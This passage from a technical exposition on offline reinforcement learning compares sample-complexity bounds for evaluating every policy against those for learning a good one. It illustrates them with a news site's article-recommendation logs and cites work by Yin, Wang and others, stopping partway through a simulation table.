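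In lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson states the simulation lemma itself as an identity of this kind for discounted processes. The H⁴S² rate is therefore loose only because of how the proof bounds the terms.

We can bound them more tightly by reading the log one step at a time, across all episodes. The states and actions up to step t determine d̂ₜ, and for a policy fixed in advance, Vₜ₊₁ does not depend on the log. Only the next states are still random. In the fictitious model their estimated probabilities are correct on average, so the contribution of step t has mean zero given everything before it. The contributions therefore form a martingale difference sequence, like the errors in an adaptively collected log. Errors from different steps tend to cancel, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

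Given the log up to step t, the variance of that step's contribution is

Σₛ Σₐ [d̂ₜ(s, a)² / nₜ(s, a)] · Var[Vₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a],

where nₜ(s, a) is the number of visits to the pair, apart from pairs whose transition probabilities the fictitious estimator has replaced. Values can be as large as H, so a crude bound on each variance is of order H²/(n·d_m), and the total over H steps is of order H³/(n·d_m).

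This overcounts, because an episode cannot have large swings in value at every step. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. By the law of total variance, the average variances of Vₜ₊₁ given the current state and action therefore sum to at most H²/4 over all steps. For example, if the first article determines whether a reader stays engaged for the whole session, all the variance comes from the first transition. The variance of the estimate is therefore of order H²/(n·d_m), plus a smaller term because the roll-in distribution is also estimated.

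Freedman's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality for martingales, turns this variance into a pointwise bound. For any fixed policy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|v̂(π) − v(π)| ≤ c·√(H²·log(HSA/δ)/(n·d_m)) + a lower-order term of about H²·√(SA)/(n·d_m).

The first term alone requires H²/(d_m·ε²) episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This number now depends on S only through d_m and the logarithm. The simulation lemma requires accurate estimates of all S transition probabilities for each pair, but here we only need to estimate the average of a single function, Vₜ₊₁, over the next states.

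Wang (2021), in *Uniform OPE and Near-Optimal Offline Learning*, compares this rate with an earlier estimator's. The earlier estimator uses transitions between states and reweights actions at each step to correct for the logging policy. Its bound corresponds to H³/(d_m·ε²) episodes. The plug-in estimator avoids the extra factor of H by counting transitions separately for each action.

### From one policy to all policies

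The martingale argument fails for a policy chosen from the log, because Vₜ₊₁ then depends on the next states whose randomness the argument uses. One remedy is a union bound over all deterministic policies. Each policy picks one of A actions in each of S states at each of H steps, so there are A^(HS) of them. With 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, that is 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰.

Giving each policy a failure probability of δ/A^(HS) increases log(1/δ) by HS·log A, which is only 277 in this example. The bound on the error grows as the square root of that logarithm, so the required number of episodes grows by a factor of about HS, from H²/(d_m·ε²) to

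H³S/(d_m·ε²).

The lower-order term grows faster, to about H³·S^(3/2)·A^(1/2)/(n·d_m).

Yin and colleagues' proof has a gap here, which a small change closes. The proof applies Freedman's inequality to whole steps, which introduces a term equal to log(1/δ) times a step's largest possible contribution, about H/√(n·d_m). For one policy, this term adds only an extra logarithm. After the union bound, however, log(1/δ) is of order HS, and the term exceeds the stated bound by about that factor. Applying the inequality to each visit instead reduces the largest contribution to about 2H/(n·d_m), and the stated rate follows.

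The theorem is for deterministic policies, but it covers stochastic ones as well. In the two-step log, the estimated click rates for restless readers are 0.25 for the match report and 0 for the election story. Suppose the true rates are 0.20 and 0.15. If a policy shows restless readers the match report with probability p, its estimated value for such a reader is wrong by

0.05·p − 0.15·(1 − p).

This is linear in p, rising from −0.15 at p = 0 to 0.05 at p = 1. Its absolute value is largest at an endpoint, where the policy is deterministic for these readers. Mixing the two articles makes the error smaller, and at p = 0.75 it is zero.

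The same holds in general. An episode is in only one state at step t, so the probability of taking action a in state s at step t appears at most once, as a factor, in the probability of any trajectory. With all other choices fixed, v(π), v̂(π) and their difference are linear in the action probabilities for that state and step. We can therefore replace the random choice with one of its actions without reducing the absolute error. Doing this for each of the HS combinations of state and step gives a deterministic policy whose error is at least as large. The uniform error over all policies thus equals the uniform error over deterministic ones.

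### Bounding the model instead of each policy

Yin and colleagues treat stochastic policies separately, with a proof that does not count policies. They first show that the largest error over all policies stays close to its expected value. To do this, they trim the log until every pair has the same number of visits, N, and arrange these visits into N independent bundles, each with one visit to every pair. Changing one bundle moves the largest error by at most 2H²/N, so by McDiarmid's inequality the largest error exceeds its expected value by at most about √(H⁴·log(HSA/δ)/(n·d_m)).

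The second part bounds the expected value using the errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy. Yin and colleagues use the term "Rademacher-type complexity", but the proof involves no coin flips. An estimate of a probability p from N visits is typically off by about √(p/N), which is much less than 1/√N when p is small. The proof bounds the relative error for transitions with probability above 1/S and the absolute error for the rest. Over all S next states, the errors add up to about √(S/N), compared with S/√N in the simulation lemma. With 20 states and 10,000 visits, these totals are 0.045 and 0.2.

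Together, the two parts give

max |v̂(π) − v(π)| ≤ c·[√(H⁴·log(HSA/δ)/(n·d_m)) + √(H⁴·S·log(nHSA)/(n·d_m))],

where the maximum runs over all policies. This corresponds to H⁴S/(d_m·ε²) episodes, a factor of S fewer than the simulation lemma requires.

The simulation lemma can make the same saving. Yin and colleagues mention in an appendix that a standard refinement brings it to H⁴S/(d_m·ε²). If every pair has at least N visits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

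ε_P ≤ √(S/N) + √(2·log(HSA/δ)/N),

and multiplying by H² gives a uniform bound of the same order. The longer proof therefore improves on the original form of the lemma but not on the refined one.

Yin and colleagues add that if δ is below e^(−S), the bound becomes

2c·√(H⁴·log(nHSA/δ)/(n·d_m)),

with no explicit factor of S. But δ < e^(−S) means that log(1/δ) is greater than S, so S has only moved into the logarithm of the failure probability. With 20 states, the condition requires a failure probability below about two in a billion, and with 1,000 states one below 10⁻⁴³⁴. A site that is content with 95 per cent confidence gains nothing.

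The simplified formula also does not follow from the two-part bound. Replacing S with log(1/δ) in the bound's second term gives the product log(1/δ)·log(nHSA), whereas log(nHSA/δ) is the sum of those two logarithms. For 20 states, 10 steps, 4 actions, 16 million episodes and δ = e⁻²⁰, the product is about 465 and the sum is about 43. The refined simulation lemma does lead to a single logarithm, because its S is not multiplied by a logarithm.

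### Comparing the sample sizes

The table compares the leading terms, without constants and logarithms, for H = 10, S = 20, A = 4, ε = 1 and d_m = 1/80, which is the upper limit 1/(SA). Values lie between 0 and 10.

| Argument | Policies covered | Leading term | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale | One fixed policy | H²/(d_m·ε²) | 8,000 |
| Martingale and union bound | All deterministic policies | H³S/(d_m·ε²) | 1.6 million |
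| Two-part proof | All policies | H⁴S/(d_m·ε²) | 16 million |
| Simulation lemma, original form | All policies | H⁴S²/(d_m·ε²) | 320 million |

Bounding the error for all deterministic policies instead of one multiplies the number of episodes needed by HS = 200. The largest error always occurs at a deterministic policy, so the figure of 1.6 million episodes applies to stochastic policies too.

However, the lower-order terms are too large to ignore at these sample sizes. The lower-order term is about 8.9, almost the whole range of possible values, both in the pointwise bound with 8,000 episodes and in the union bound with 1.6 million. To reduce the sum of the leading and lower-order terms to 1, we need about 100,000 episodes for one policy and 20 million for all of them, which is more than the 16 million needed in the two-part proof. The union bound does better when ε is smaller, because its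 lower-order term falls as 1/n and its leading term only as 1/√n. For ε = 0.1, it needs roughly 390 million episodes, compared with 1.6 billion for the two-part proof.

The factor of H² in the refined simulation lemma is larger than necessary. The errors in a pair's transition probabilities sum to zero, so only differences between the values of the next states matter, and after step t these are at most H − t. This replaces H² = 100 with (9 + 8 + … + 1)/2 = 22.5. If the rewards are known, every episode starts in the same state, and each pair gets at least half of its expected visits, then 6.4 million episodes guarantee a uniform error of at most 1 with 95 per cent confidence. This is below the 16 million in the table, even though it includes all constants and logarithms. The table shows how the bounds grow with H and S, but it is a poor guide to how many episodes a site needs to log.

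For a particular policy, 1/d_m may overstate the difficulty as well. Wang gives the leading term of the mean squared error as

(1/n) · Σₜ Σₛ Σₐ [dₜ^π(s, a)² / dₜ^μ(s, a)] · Var[rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a],

where rₜ is the random reward at step t. Suppose that a deterministic policy π and the logging policy μ both visit the 20 states equally often, and that μ picks each action with probability one quarter. Then π takes its chosen actions four times as often as μ does, so the variances get a factor of 4 and not 80. With 8,000 episodes, the standard error from this term is at most 0.11.

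### A simulation with two states

Yin and colleagues checked the dependence on the horizon in a simulated process with two states and two actions. One action always keeps the process in its current state. The other moves it at random: from one state it leads to either state with equal probability, and from the other it keeps the process there with probability 3/4. Pseudo-random numbers determine which state is which at each step. The rewards also change over time and are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The logging policy chose both actions with equal probability. Yin and colleagues generated 100 logs of 2,048 episodes for each horizon.

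They did not measure the uniform error, because that would mean finding the policy with the largest error. A computer could check all 2²⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies for 10 steps, but not the 2²⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 steps. The backward pass that finds the best policy in a single model does not work here, because the error is a difference between values in two models. The same policy reaches a given state with different probabilities in the true and the empirical model, so the action that maximises the error there depends on the policy's earlier choices.

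They therefore measured the suboptimality of the empirically best policy, which is easy to compute when the true process is known. Half of this suboptimality is a lower bound on the uniform error, by the 2ε argument.

For a fixed policy, the error grew roughly in proportion to the horizon H, as the pointwise bound predicts. The suboptimality of the empirically best policy grew roughly as H^(3/2), so doubling the horizon multiplied it by about 2.8. With 1,000 steps, it still averaged only 0.11 per cent of the best achievable value. The error in the empirically best policy's own estimate grew more slowly than H^(3/2), which Yin and colleagues attribute to their example not being the hardest case for that quantity.

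An H^(3/2) growth in the error matches the H³ in the union bound. But the process had two states throughout, so the simulation cannot show how the error depends on S, which is where the union bound differs from the lower bound that Yin and colleagues proved. The union bound's H³S/(d_m·ε²) episodes exceed that lower bound by a factor of S.

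## Why evaluating every policy takes more data than finding a good one

Yin and Wang showed that the union bound's extra factor of S is unavoidable for model-based methods when the transition probabilities are the same at every step. They assume known rewards, so only the transitions need estimating, and they pool the visits to each state-action pair over all steps. (With pooling, d_m is the smallest non-zero probability of a pair, averaged over the steps.) Apart from constants and logarithms, evaluating every policy to within ε takes at least

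H²S/(d_m·ε²)

episodes, whereas H²/(d_m·ε²) are enough to find a policy within ε of the best.

### Testing every set of next states

A two-step example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose that after the first article a reader moves to one of 100 equally likely states. At the second step, every reader clicks on the match report if it appears and nobody clicks on the election story. A policy's choices at that step are described by the set B of states in which it shows the match report, and its expected clicks there are P(B), the probability of landing in B. The plug-in estimate is P̂(B), the share of logged readers who landed in B. Since there is a policy for every set, the uniform error is the largest value of |P̂(B) − P(B)| over all sets. This equals half the sum of the absolute errors in the 100 probabilities, and it is reached by the set of states where more than 1% of logged readers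 landed.

With 10,000 logged readers, each state's frequency is off by about 0.0008 on average. The absolute errors for the 100 states add up to about 0.08, so the estimated probability of the worst set of states is off by about 0.04. For a set fixed in advance, positive and negative errors largely cancel, and the standard error is at most 0.005. The standard error has the same limit for the mean of any fixed function of the next state with values between 0 and 1. Reducing the error on the worst set to 0.005 would take about 64 times as many readers.

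A better estimator of the probabilities would not help much. Yin and Wang cite a 2015 result by Han, Jiao and Weissman implying that no estimator of a distribution over S outcomes can guarantee a total absolute error below the order of √(S/N) from N samples. In hard cases the log contains only about n·d_m visits to the relevant pair, so the uniform error is at least of order √(S/(n·d_m)).

Finding the best policy is easy in this example. That policy shows the match report in all 100 states, and its estimate is correct on every log because the frequencies add up to 1. The policy with the largest error shows the report in about half the states. Its estimate is 0.54 instead of 0.50, still far below the best policy's estimate of 1. A uniform bound has to control such errors even though they cannot affect which policy is chosen.

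### Longer episodes and lower bounds for learning

Yin and Wang's extension to longer episodes has a gap. They choose rewards so that the reward at each step is at least as large as all later rewards combined. With these rewards, the largest possible total still to come shrinks at least fourfold with every step. That total is negligible halfway through a long episode, but the proof treats the reward there as bounded away from zero.

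A different example supports their rate. Readers start on a front page and leave it with probability 1/H at each step, moving to one of S sections, where they stay until the session ends. In every section, one article gets a click at each step and the other gets none. A policy that always shows the same article in a given section corresponds to the set B of sections where it shows the article that gets clicks. Its value for a reader on the front page is about 0.37·H·q(B), where q(B) is the probability that a departing reader goes to a section in B. If the log contains about n·H·d_m visits to the front page with a given article, only about n·d_m of them end in a departure. The error in q(B) for the worst set is therefore of order √(S/(n·d_m)), and multiplying by H gives the stated bound.

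The front-page example also shows why even finding a good policy takes data. Suppose departing readers have either a good session, with a click at every step, or a bad one, with no clicks. The better of two front-page articles raises the chance of a good session by τ, so always showing the worse one loses about τ·H clicks. To keep the loss below ε, the site must detect a difference of ε/H in that chance, which takes about H²/ε² departures and therefore H²/(d_m·ε²) episodes. If the better article changes unpredictably from step to step, the site must learn the choice for each step separately, with only 1/H as many departures for each, so it needs H³/(d_m·ε²) episodes.

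In *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction*, Yin, Bai and Wang (2021) proved that the H² lower bound holds for every learning method. The H³ bound for time-varying transitions comes from earlier work by Yin and colleagues on uniform convergence. Both bounds also apply to uniform evaluation, by the 2ε argument.

The table gives the leading terms for H = 10, S = 20, d_m = 1/80 and ε = 1, without constants and logarithms.

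| Task | Time-invariant transitions | Time-varying transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a policy within ε of the best | H²/(d_m·ε²) = 8,000 | H³/(d_m·ε²) = 80,000 |
| Evaluating every policy to within ε | H²S/(d_m·ε²) = 160,000 | H³S/(d_m·ε²) = 1.6 million |

The last entry is the union bound described earlier. Yin and Wang consider it rate-optimal for model-based methods, reasoning that time-varying transitions introduce another factor of H, but they give no separate proof.

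### Estimators that do not use a model

Yin and Wang's lower bound applies only to methods that produce one set of transition probabilities and compute every policy's value from it. It leaves open whether a method that estimates each policy's value in some other way could use less data.

A short argument rules this out for the two-step example. Suppose some method estimates the probability of every set of next states to within ε. One can then choose a probability distribution that agrees with all these estimates to within ε, which must exist because the true distribution does so. Any such distribution is within 2ε of the truth on every set, so its total absolute error is at most 4ε. The limit of Han, Jiao and Weissman applies to this distribution, and therefore to the original estimates up to a constant. The same argument works for the front page with S sections.

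These are worst cases over all policies, and a smaller class of policies may need much less data. For one-step problems, the VC dimension measures how much data a class needs. According to Yin and Wang, it is an open problem to find a comparable measure for multi-step policy classes that captures both kinds of uniform convergence.

### Policies close to the empirical optimum

The 2ε argument needs only a pointwise bound for π* and a uniform bound over a class that is certain to contain π̂. Applying it with a uniform bound over all policies would bring back the factor of S.

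Yin and Wang use the *local policy class*, which consists of all policies π with

|V̂ₜ^π(s) − V̂ₜ^π̂(s)| ≤ ε_opt for every step t and state s,

where V̂ₜ^π(s) is the estimated value of following π from state s at step t. This is the state-by-state condition from the guarantee for imperfect planning. The class may include policies that act very differently from π̂, as long as their estimated values are close.

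If ε_opt is at most √(H/S) and n is at least of order H·log(HSA/δ)/d_m, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in the local class has an error of at most

C·[√(H²·ι/(n·d_m)) + H^(5/2)·√S·ι/(n·d_m)], with ι = log(HSA/δ),

from every starting state and first action. The first term has no explicit factor of S and matches the lower bound for learning. The theorem therefore makes empirical risk minimisation rate-optimal, and an inexact planner adds only its ε_opt. With 100 steps and 1,000 states, the limit on ε_opt is 0.32, compared with 0.01 in the earlier theorem for time-varying transitions.

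The second term matters at practical sample sizes. For the example in the table, again without constants and logarithms, the two terms together give these figures:

| ε | Learning, first term only | Learning, both terms | Evaluating every policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 150,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 800,000 | 2.6 million | 16 million |
| 0.01 | 80 million | 100 million | 1.6 billion |

For ε = 1, the number of episodes that guarantees learning is almost as large as the lower bound for evaluation. The ratio of the evaluation bound to the learning bound approaches S = 20 only when ε is small.

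The rate does not require an accurate transition model. With 1,000 possible next states and 100 visits to a state-action pair, at least 900 of the estimated transition probabilities are zero, and the total absolute error of the estimates may be close to its maximum of 2. As with a fixed policy, only the average of one function over the next states needs to be accurate, but here that function is the estimated value of continuing, which is itself computed from the log.

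### Restoring independence

At each step, the error in the value of π̂ involves the product

Σ [P̂(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)] · V̂ₜ₊₁(s′),

where V̂ₜ₊₁ is the highest estimated value from step t + 1 onwards. If V̂ₜ₊₁ were independent of the transitions that determine P̂, Bernstein's inequality would bound this sum without any union bound over policies.

With time-varying transitions, V̂ₜ₊₁ and P̂ₜ are nearly independent, because the backward pass computes V̂ₜ₊₁ from records of step t + 1 and later, while P̂ₜ uses only where readers went after step t. The only dependence is through the visit counts, which trimming the log can equalise. But because π̂ depends on the log, the errors from different steps may share a sign, so the proof adds their standard deviations instead of their variances. The variances of the values sum to at most H²/4 over an episode, so the H standard deviations sum to at most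 H^(3/2)/2. Dividing by √(n·d_m) gives the H³ rate.

Other policies in the local class have estimated values within ε_opt of V̂ₜ₊₁. At each step, this difference adds to the error at most ε_opt times the total absolute error in the transition probabilities, or about H·ε_opt·√(S/N) over an episode with N visits per pair. If ε_opt is at most √(H/S), the added error is no larger than √(H³/N), which is the same order as the main term. The stricter limit of √H/S for time-varying transitions comes from using a looser bound on the transition error, S/√N instead of √(S/N).

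Pooling all steps raises N from about n·d_m to n·H·d_m, which reduces the H³ to H². But P̂ and V̂ₜ₊₁ are then no longer independent, because the same recorded transition enters both. Agarwal and colleagues had used an *absorbing model* to solve this problem for discounted processes. For a given state s, they alter the empirical model so that the process never leaves s and collects a fixed reward u there at every step. The values in the altered model don't depend on the recorded transitions out of s, so they are independent of P̂(·|s, a).

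If u is chosen correctly, the altered model has the same optimal values as the original empirical model. But the correct u depends on the logged data, so Agarwal and colleagues take a union bound over a grid of possible values. In an episode of H steps, the absorbing state needs a separate reward for each step. The grid then has at least H^H points, and the logarithm of that number brings back a factor of H.

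Yin and Wang's *singleton-absorbing model* avoids the grid. They use the true optimal values V*ₜ(s) to set the rewards in the absorbing state to

uₜ = V*ₜ(s) − V*ₜ₊₁(s).

Suppose engaged readers click with probability 0.75 and restless ones with probability 0.25. After each step, an engaged reader stays engaged with probability 0.8, while restless readers stay restless. In a three-step session, an engaged reader has a value of 1.97 expected clicks at the first step, 1.40 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The absorbing rewards are therefore 0.57, 0.65 and 0.75, and adding them from any step onwards gives the engaged reader's value at that step.

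These rewards are unknown, but the proof only requires that they exist and don't depend on the log. With them, the altered empirical model's values no longer match the original's exactly, but differ by at most 2H times the largest error in the estimated optimal values. This bound shrinks as 1/√N, and the proof multiplies it by a transition error that also shrinks as 1/√N. The product, which shrinks as 1/N, is part of the theorem's second term and gives that term its factor of √S.

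Yin, Bai and Wang had reached the H² rate with an algorithm that uses a fresh part of the log for each round of updates, whereas the absorbing model lets the planner use the whole log throughout. But their algorithm needs only single-policy coverage. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that such coverage is not enough for evaluating many policies at once.

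### Learning when uniform convergence fails

Sometimes a finite log is enough to find a good policy, but no amount of data is enough to evaluate every policy accurately. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan (2010), whom Yin and Wang cite, showed that some learning problems are solvable even though uniform convergence fails. For example, suppose the policy class contains every lookup table that assigns each reader one of two articles. The log records how each reader would respond to every article, and each of the two articles gets a click from a tenth of readers, independently. A table that memorises the clicks has an estimate of 0.19 and a true value of 0.10, however long the log is. Now add a policy that shows everyone a third article that every reader clicks. Its estimate is 1 on every log, so empirical risk minimisation picks this optimal policy, although the uniform error is still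 at least 0.09.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also found less trivial problems in which empirical risk minimisation itself fails but another method learns. *Stability* is the condition that characterises learnability in their setting. It means roughly that replacing one example hardly changes the quality of the result.

### Estimating differences between policies

Errors that two policies share cancel when the site compares them, so estimating differences is another way to save data. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far this can go when the learner may choose how to collect the data. Their target is

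|estimated difference − true difference| ≤ ⅓·max(ε, Δ(π)),

where the differences are between π and a common reference policy, and Δ(π) is the loss from choosing π. (For the best policy, Δ is the gap to the runner-up.) A clearly bad policy needs only a rough estimate. With ε = 0.03, a policy that is 0.3 worse than the best needs an accuracy of 0.1, while a close competitor needs 0.01 and about 100 times as much data at the same variance.

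Estimating differences between policies is enough in contextual bandits but not in multi-step problems. For example, two policies might open with the same article. Of every 100 readers, 97 then reach a state where the policies agree, two become commuters and one becomes a night reader. Only the first policy gets a click from the commuters, and only the second from the night reader, so the first is better by 0.01 clicks per reader.

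If about half of the other 97 readers click, estimating one policy's value with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 sessions. Estimating the difference between the policies with the same standard error takes only about 300, because the clicks of those 97 readers cancel out. If the rare groups and the gap are ten times smaller, reaching a standard error equal to the gap takes 250,000 sessions for one policy's value and 3,000 for the difference. In this example, the number of sessions needed grows as 1/ε² for separate evaluation and as 1/ε for comparison.

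A learner could use other opening articles to send many readers straight to the rare states and quickly learn what they click on there. But this would not show how many readers reach those states after the opening article that both policies use. Narang and colleagues proved that, in an example of this kind, every method needs at least (1/ε)·log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes, even though the usual measure of how hard it is to estimate differences stays below 15 for every ε. A contextual bandit does not need these extra episodes, because actions do not affect which contexts occur.

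The proposed remedy is to run one reference policy to learn which states it reaches, then estimate how every other policy deviates from it. In the paper's example, the main term in the amount of data needed is 3H/ε, compared with at least H/ε² for evaluating each policy separately. The full guarantee also includes a term of order 1/ε^(5/3), which is larger than 1/ε when ε is small, so the proven reduction in data is smaller than the main terms suggest. The algorithm also goes through the policies one by one, which is impossible for a class of A^(HS) policies.

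The idea suits a site that has used one policy for years. Narang and colleagues note that such a site knows the frequencies under that policy almost exactly, so it only needs exploratory data on the deviations.

### When the best action is clearly best

Learning can also improve faster with n than evaluation does. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (Luedtke and Chambaz, 2017) proves that, in one-step problems, the loss of empirical risk minimisation shrinks faster than 1/√n for a fixed population of readers. The policy class must be a *Donsker class*, which roughly means that on a long log, policies that rarely disagree have nearly equal estimation errors. Classes with finite VC dimension qualify. Any errors from estimating rewards and logging probabilities must also vanish faster than 1/√n.

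As the log grows, π̂ agrees with some optimal policy on more and more visits, and the errors from those visits again cancel when the two policies are compared. The error in their estimated difference therefore shrinks faster than the error in either estimate. The estimated value of π̂ still has a standard error of order 1/√n, so a site needs less data to choose a policy close to optimal than to estimate that policy's value equally accurately.

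This is consistent with the lower bounds of order 1/√n by Kitagawa and Tetenov and by Athey and Wager, because those bounds allow the hardest population to change with n. Take two policies whose estimated difference has a normally distributed error with standard error 0.01. If the true gap is 0.03, the site picks the worse policy about once in 700 logs and loses 0.00004 on average. If the gap is 0.001, it picks the worse policy 46 per cent of the time but loses only 0.0005 on average. The average loss is largest, at 0.0017, when the gap is about 0.0075. Quadrupling the data eventually cuts the average loss for any fixed gap by much more than half. But the largest average loss over all gaps falls by exactly half, and it now occurs at a gap of about 0.004.

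*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) stresses that the result of Luedtke and Chambaz holds only for each population separately, with constants that depend on the population. The paper proves fast rates for the average loss, whereas Luedtke and Chambaz's rates hold only in probability.

A rate that holds for many populations at once requires a *margin condition*, which limits how many readers are nearly indifferent between the two actions. Let γ(x) be the difference in expected reward for context x. The condition is

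P(0 < |γ(x)| ≤ t) ≤ C·tᵅ for every t > 0.

Suppose the site estimates γ to within e for every context and picks the action that looks better. It can choose wrongly only for readers with |γ(x)| ≤ e. They make up at most C·eᵅ of all readers and lose at most e each, so the average loss per reader is at most C·e^(1+α). If γ is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and e = 0.05, a tenth of readers could get the wrong action, and the average loss is at most 0.005. Halving e cuts this bound to a quarter.

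For example, if e shrinks as n^(−1/3), the loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3) when α = 1. This method allows every possible policy, so it does not suit a site that must use a restricted one, such as a small decision tree. A margin also does not reduce the error in the estimated value of the chosen policy.

### One log for every reward function

The extra factor of S in the data needed for uniform evaluation is useful when the site has not settled on a reward. An editor might count clicks at first, then add weight to long visits, then penalise repeated topics. If each reward is a known function of the state and action, the transitions estimated from one log can be used for all of them.

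Yin and Wang consider two versions of this problem. In *task-agnostic learning*, the site wants a near-optimal policy for each of K reward functions, fixed before anyone sees the log. A union bound over the K tasks replaces log(HSA/δ) with log(HSAK/δ), so the number of episodes needed is at most of order H²·log K/(d_m·ε²), ignoring other logarithmic factors. In *reward-free learning*, the guarantee must hold for every possible reward function at once, and the number rises to order H²S/(d_m·ε²). They also sketch how lower bounds for learners that explore carry over to logged data, which would make both rates optimal.

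The factor of S arises because a reward function can give the S next states almost any values between 0 and H. The proof rounds these values to a grid and applies a union bound over all the resulting lists of values. The number of lists is exponential in S, so its logarithm is proportional to S. The resulting inequality also holds for the values of any policy, so the same argument gives an upper bound for evaluating every policy, and this bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

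Yet Yin and Wang point out that neither reward-free learning nor uniform evaluation implies the other. Reward-free learning means finding a good policy for every reward, while uniform evaluation means estimating the value of every policy under one reward. They need the same amount of data because both can test every set of next states. In the two-step example, changing the policy changed which states yielded a click, and changing the reward would do the same.

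For 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, covering a thousand fixed rewards instead of one increases the leading term by about 70 per cent, while covering every reward multiplies it by 20. The fixed list would need about 10⁸⁰ rewards before the two increases were equal. But the bound for K fixed rewards holds only if the rewards are chosen without looking at the log. If an editor tries a reward, inspects the policy it produces and then adjusts the reward, the adjusted reward depends on the log, so the reward-free bound covers it but the bound for K fixed rewards does not.

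## Choosing policies when the data cover some of them poorly

A single badly covered policy can make a uniform error bound useless. Suppose the news site is choosing between policy A, which shows every reader the match report, and policy B, which shows every reader a science story. Half of readers click on the match report and a fifth click on the science story. The logging policy μ showed the science story with probability 0.0001, so a log of 10,000 visits contains on average one visit in which it was shown.

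Inverse propensity weighting gives that visit a weight of 10,000. If the reader clicked, B's estimated value is 1, twice the value of A. About 18 per cent of logs contain at least one click on the science story, and on those logs empirical risk minimisation picks B, whose true value is 0.3 lower than A's. With 95 per cent confidence, Bernstein's inequality gives a uniform error bound of ε = 5.9 for the two policies, although no policy's value can exceed 1. Nearly all of that bound comes from B, since the same calculation puts A's error at no more than 0.03.

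### Ranking policies by a lower bound

Pessimism gives each policy its own error bound R(π) and picks the policy with the highest value of v̂(π) − R(π), its lower confidence bound. Call this policy π_LCB. Jin and colleagues prove their guarantee under the condition that

|v̂(π) − v(π)| ≤ R(π) for every π in Π at once.

When this holds,

v(π_LCB) ≥ v̂(π_LCB) − R(π_LCB) ≥ v̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ v(π*) − 2R(π*).

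The first and last steps use the error bounds, and the middle step holds because π_LCB has the highest lower bound, so the suboptimality is at most 2R(π*). The factor of two from the 2ε argument remains, but it now multiplies only the best policy's error bound. In the example, A's lower bound is about 0.47 and B's is −4.9 even after a lucky click, so the site picks A. The guarantee limits its loss to 0.06. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats the inequality as folklore and cites a 2020 version by Buckman and co-authors.

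The bounds R(π) must hold for all policies in the class simultaneously, because π_LCB depends on the log. For example, the estimate for the lookup table that memorises clicks was 0.1 above its true value, so a valid bound for that table must be at least 0.1. But μ chose both articles equally often in that example, so an R(π) that depends only on logging probabilities is the same for every table. Subtracting it does not change their ranking, so pessimism of this kind can protect against poor coverage but does not help when the class is too rich for the log.

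Nothing in the proof requires the comparison policy to be the best one. Replacing π* by any other policy π gives

v(π*) − v(π_LCB) ≤ min over π in Π of [v(π*) − v(π) + 2R(π)].

Suppose the best policy has value 0.60 and an error bound of 0.50, while another has value 0.57 and an error bound of 0.02. The loss is then at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.07. If the search is imperfect and returns a policy whose lower bound is within ε_opt of the highest, this limit rises by at most ε_opt.

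### Building the error bound from logging probabilities

Jin and colleagues use the doubly robust estimator with deterministic policies. Let gᵢ be the probability with which μ would have shown reader i the article that π chooses. They set R(π) = β·V(π), where V(π) is the largest of

- (1/n) · √(Σ 1/gᵢ²), summed only over visits where μ showed that article
- (1/n) · √(Σ 1/gᵢ), summed over all visits
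- (1/n) · (Σ 1/gᵢ³)^(1/4), summed over all visits

The top line reflects noise in the logged rewards, and the next line replaces the actions μ took with their probabilities. The last line is usually smaller and limits how far the top line can deviate. V(π) does not use rewards, so its validity does not depend on a model of what readers like. In the example, V is 0.01 for A and at least 1 for B.

The multiplier accounts for the size of the class. With Natarajan dimension d and k actions, the theorem requires β to be at least

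10 · √(2·[d·log(nk²) + log(16/δ)]).

If μ takes the best policy's action with probability at least g* for every context, the loss is at most of order √(d·log(nk²)/(g*·n)), apart from a factor that depends on δ. Jin and colleagues also show that every method has an expected loss of at least 0.12·√(d/(g*·n)) on some problem of this kind, if the log is long enough. Guarantees for empirical risk minimisation depend instead on the smallest logging probability of any action. If g* is 0.5 and another article has a logging probability of 0.001, replacing g* with 0.001 would make the upper bound about 22 times as large.

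The constants are again large. With two equally likely articles and 100,000 visits, 2β·V(π*) for the cut-off policies is 0.55 at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 3.6 million visits. In practice, Jin and colleagues therefore choose β by cross-validation, and so lose the formal guarantee.

The approach also works for logs from a policy that adapts over time. If the logging probability of the best policy's actions falls no faster than t^(−γ), the loss after T visits is of order √(d/T^(1−γ)), up to logarithms. The probabilities of other actions can fall much faster, so a site that gradually stops showing bad articles can keep the 1/√T rate, which earlier guarantees did not allow. The method requires the true logging probabilities, and Jin and colleagues leave open the case where they must be estimated. Estimation is hardest for rare actions, where the weights are also most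 sensitive to error.

### Simulations and 33 datasets

Jin and colleagues first compared the two rules on problems with five actions and no context. They divided the mean rewards below by √n, so that the gaps between them shrank as fast as the sampling error, and ran each case 1,000 times.

| Case | Mean rewards before scaling | Logging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Best action well covered | 0, 0.05, 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 0.07, 0.90, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
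| Second-best well covered | 0, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01, −0.01 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.80, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Equal coverage | 0, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 | 0.20 each |

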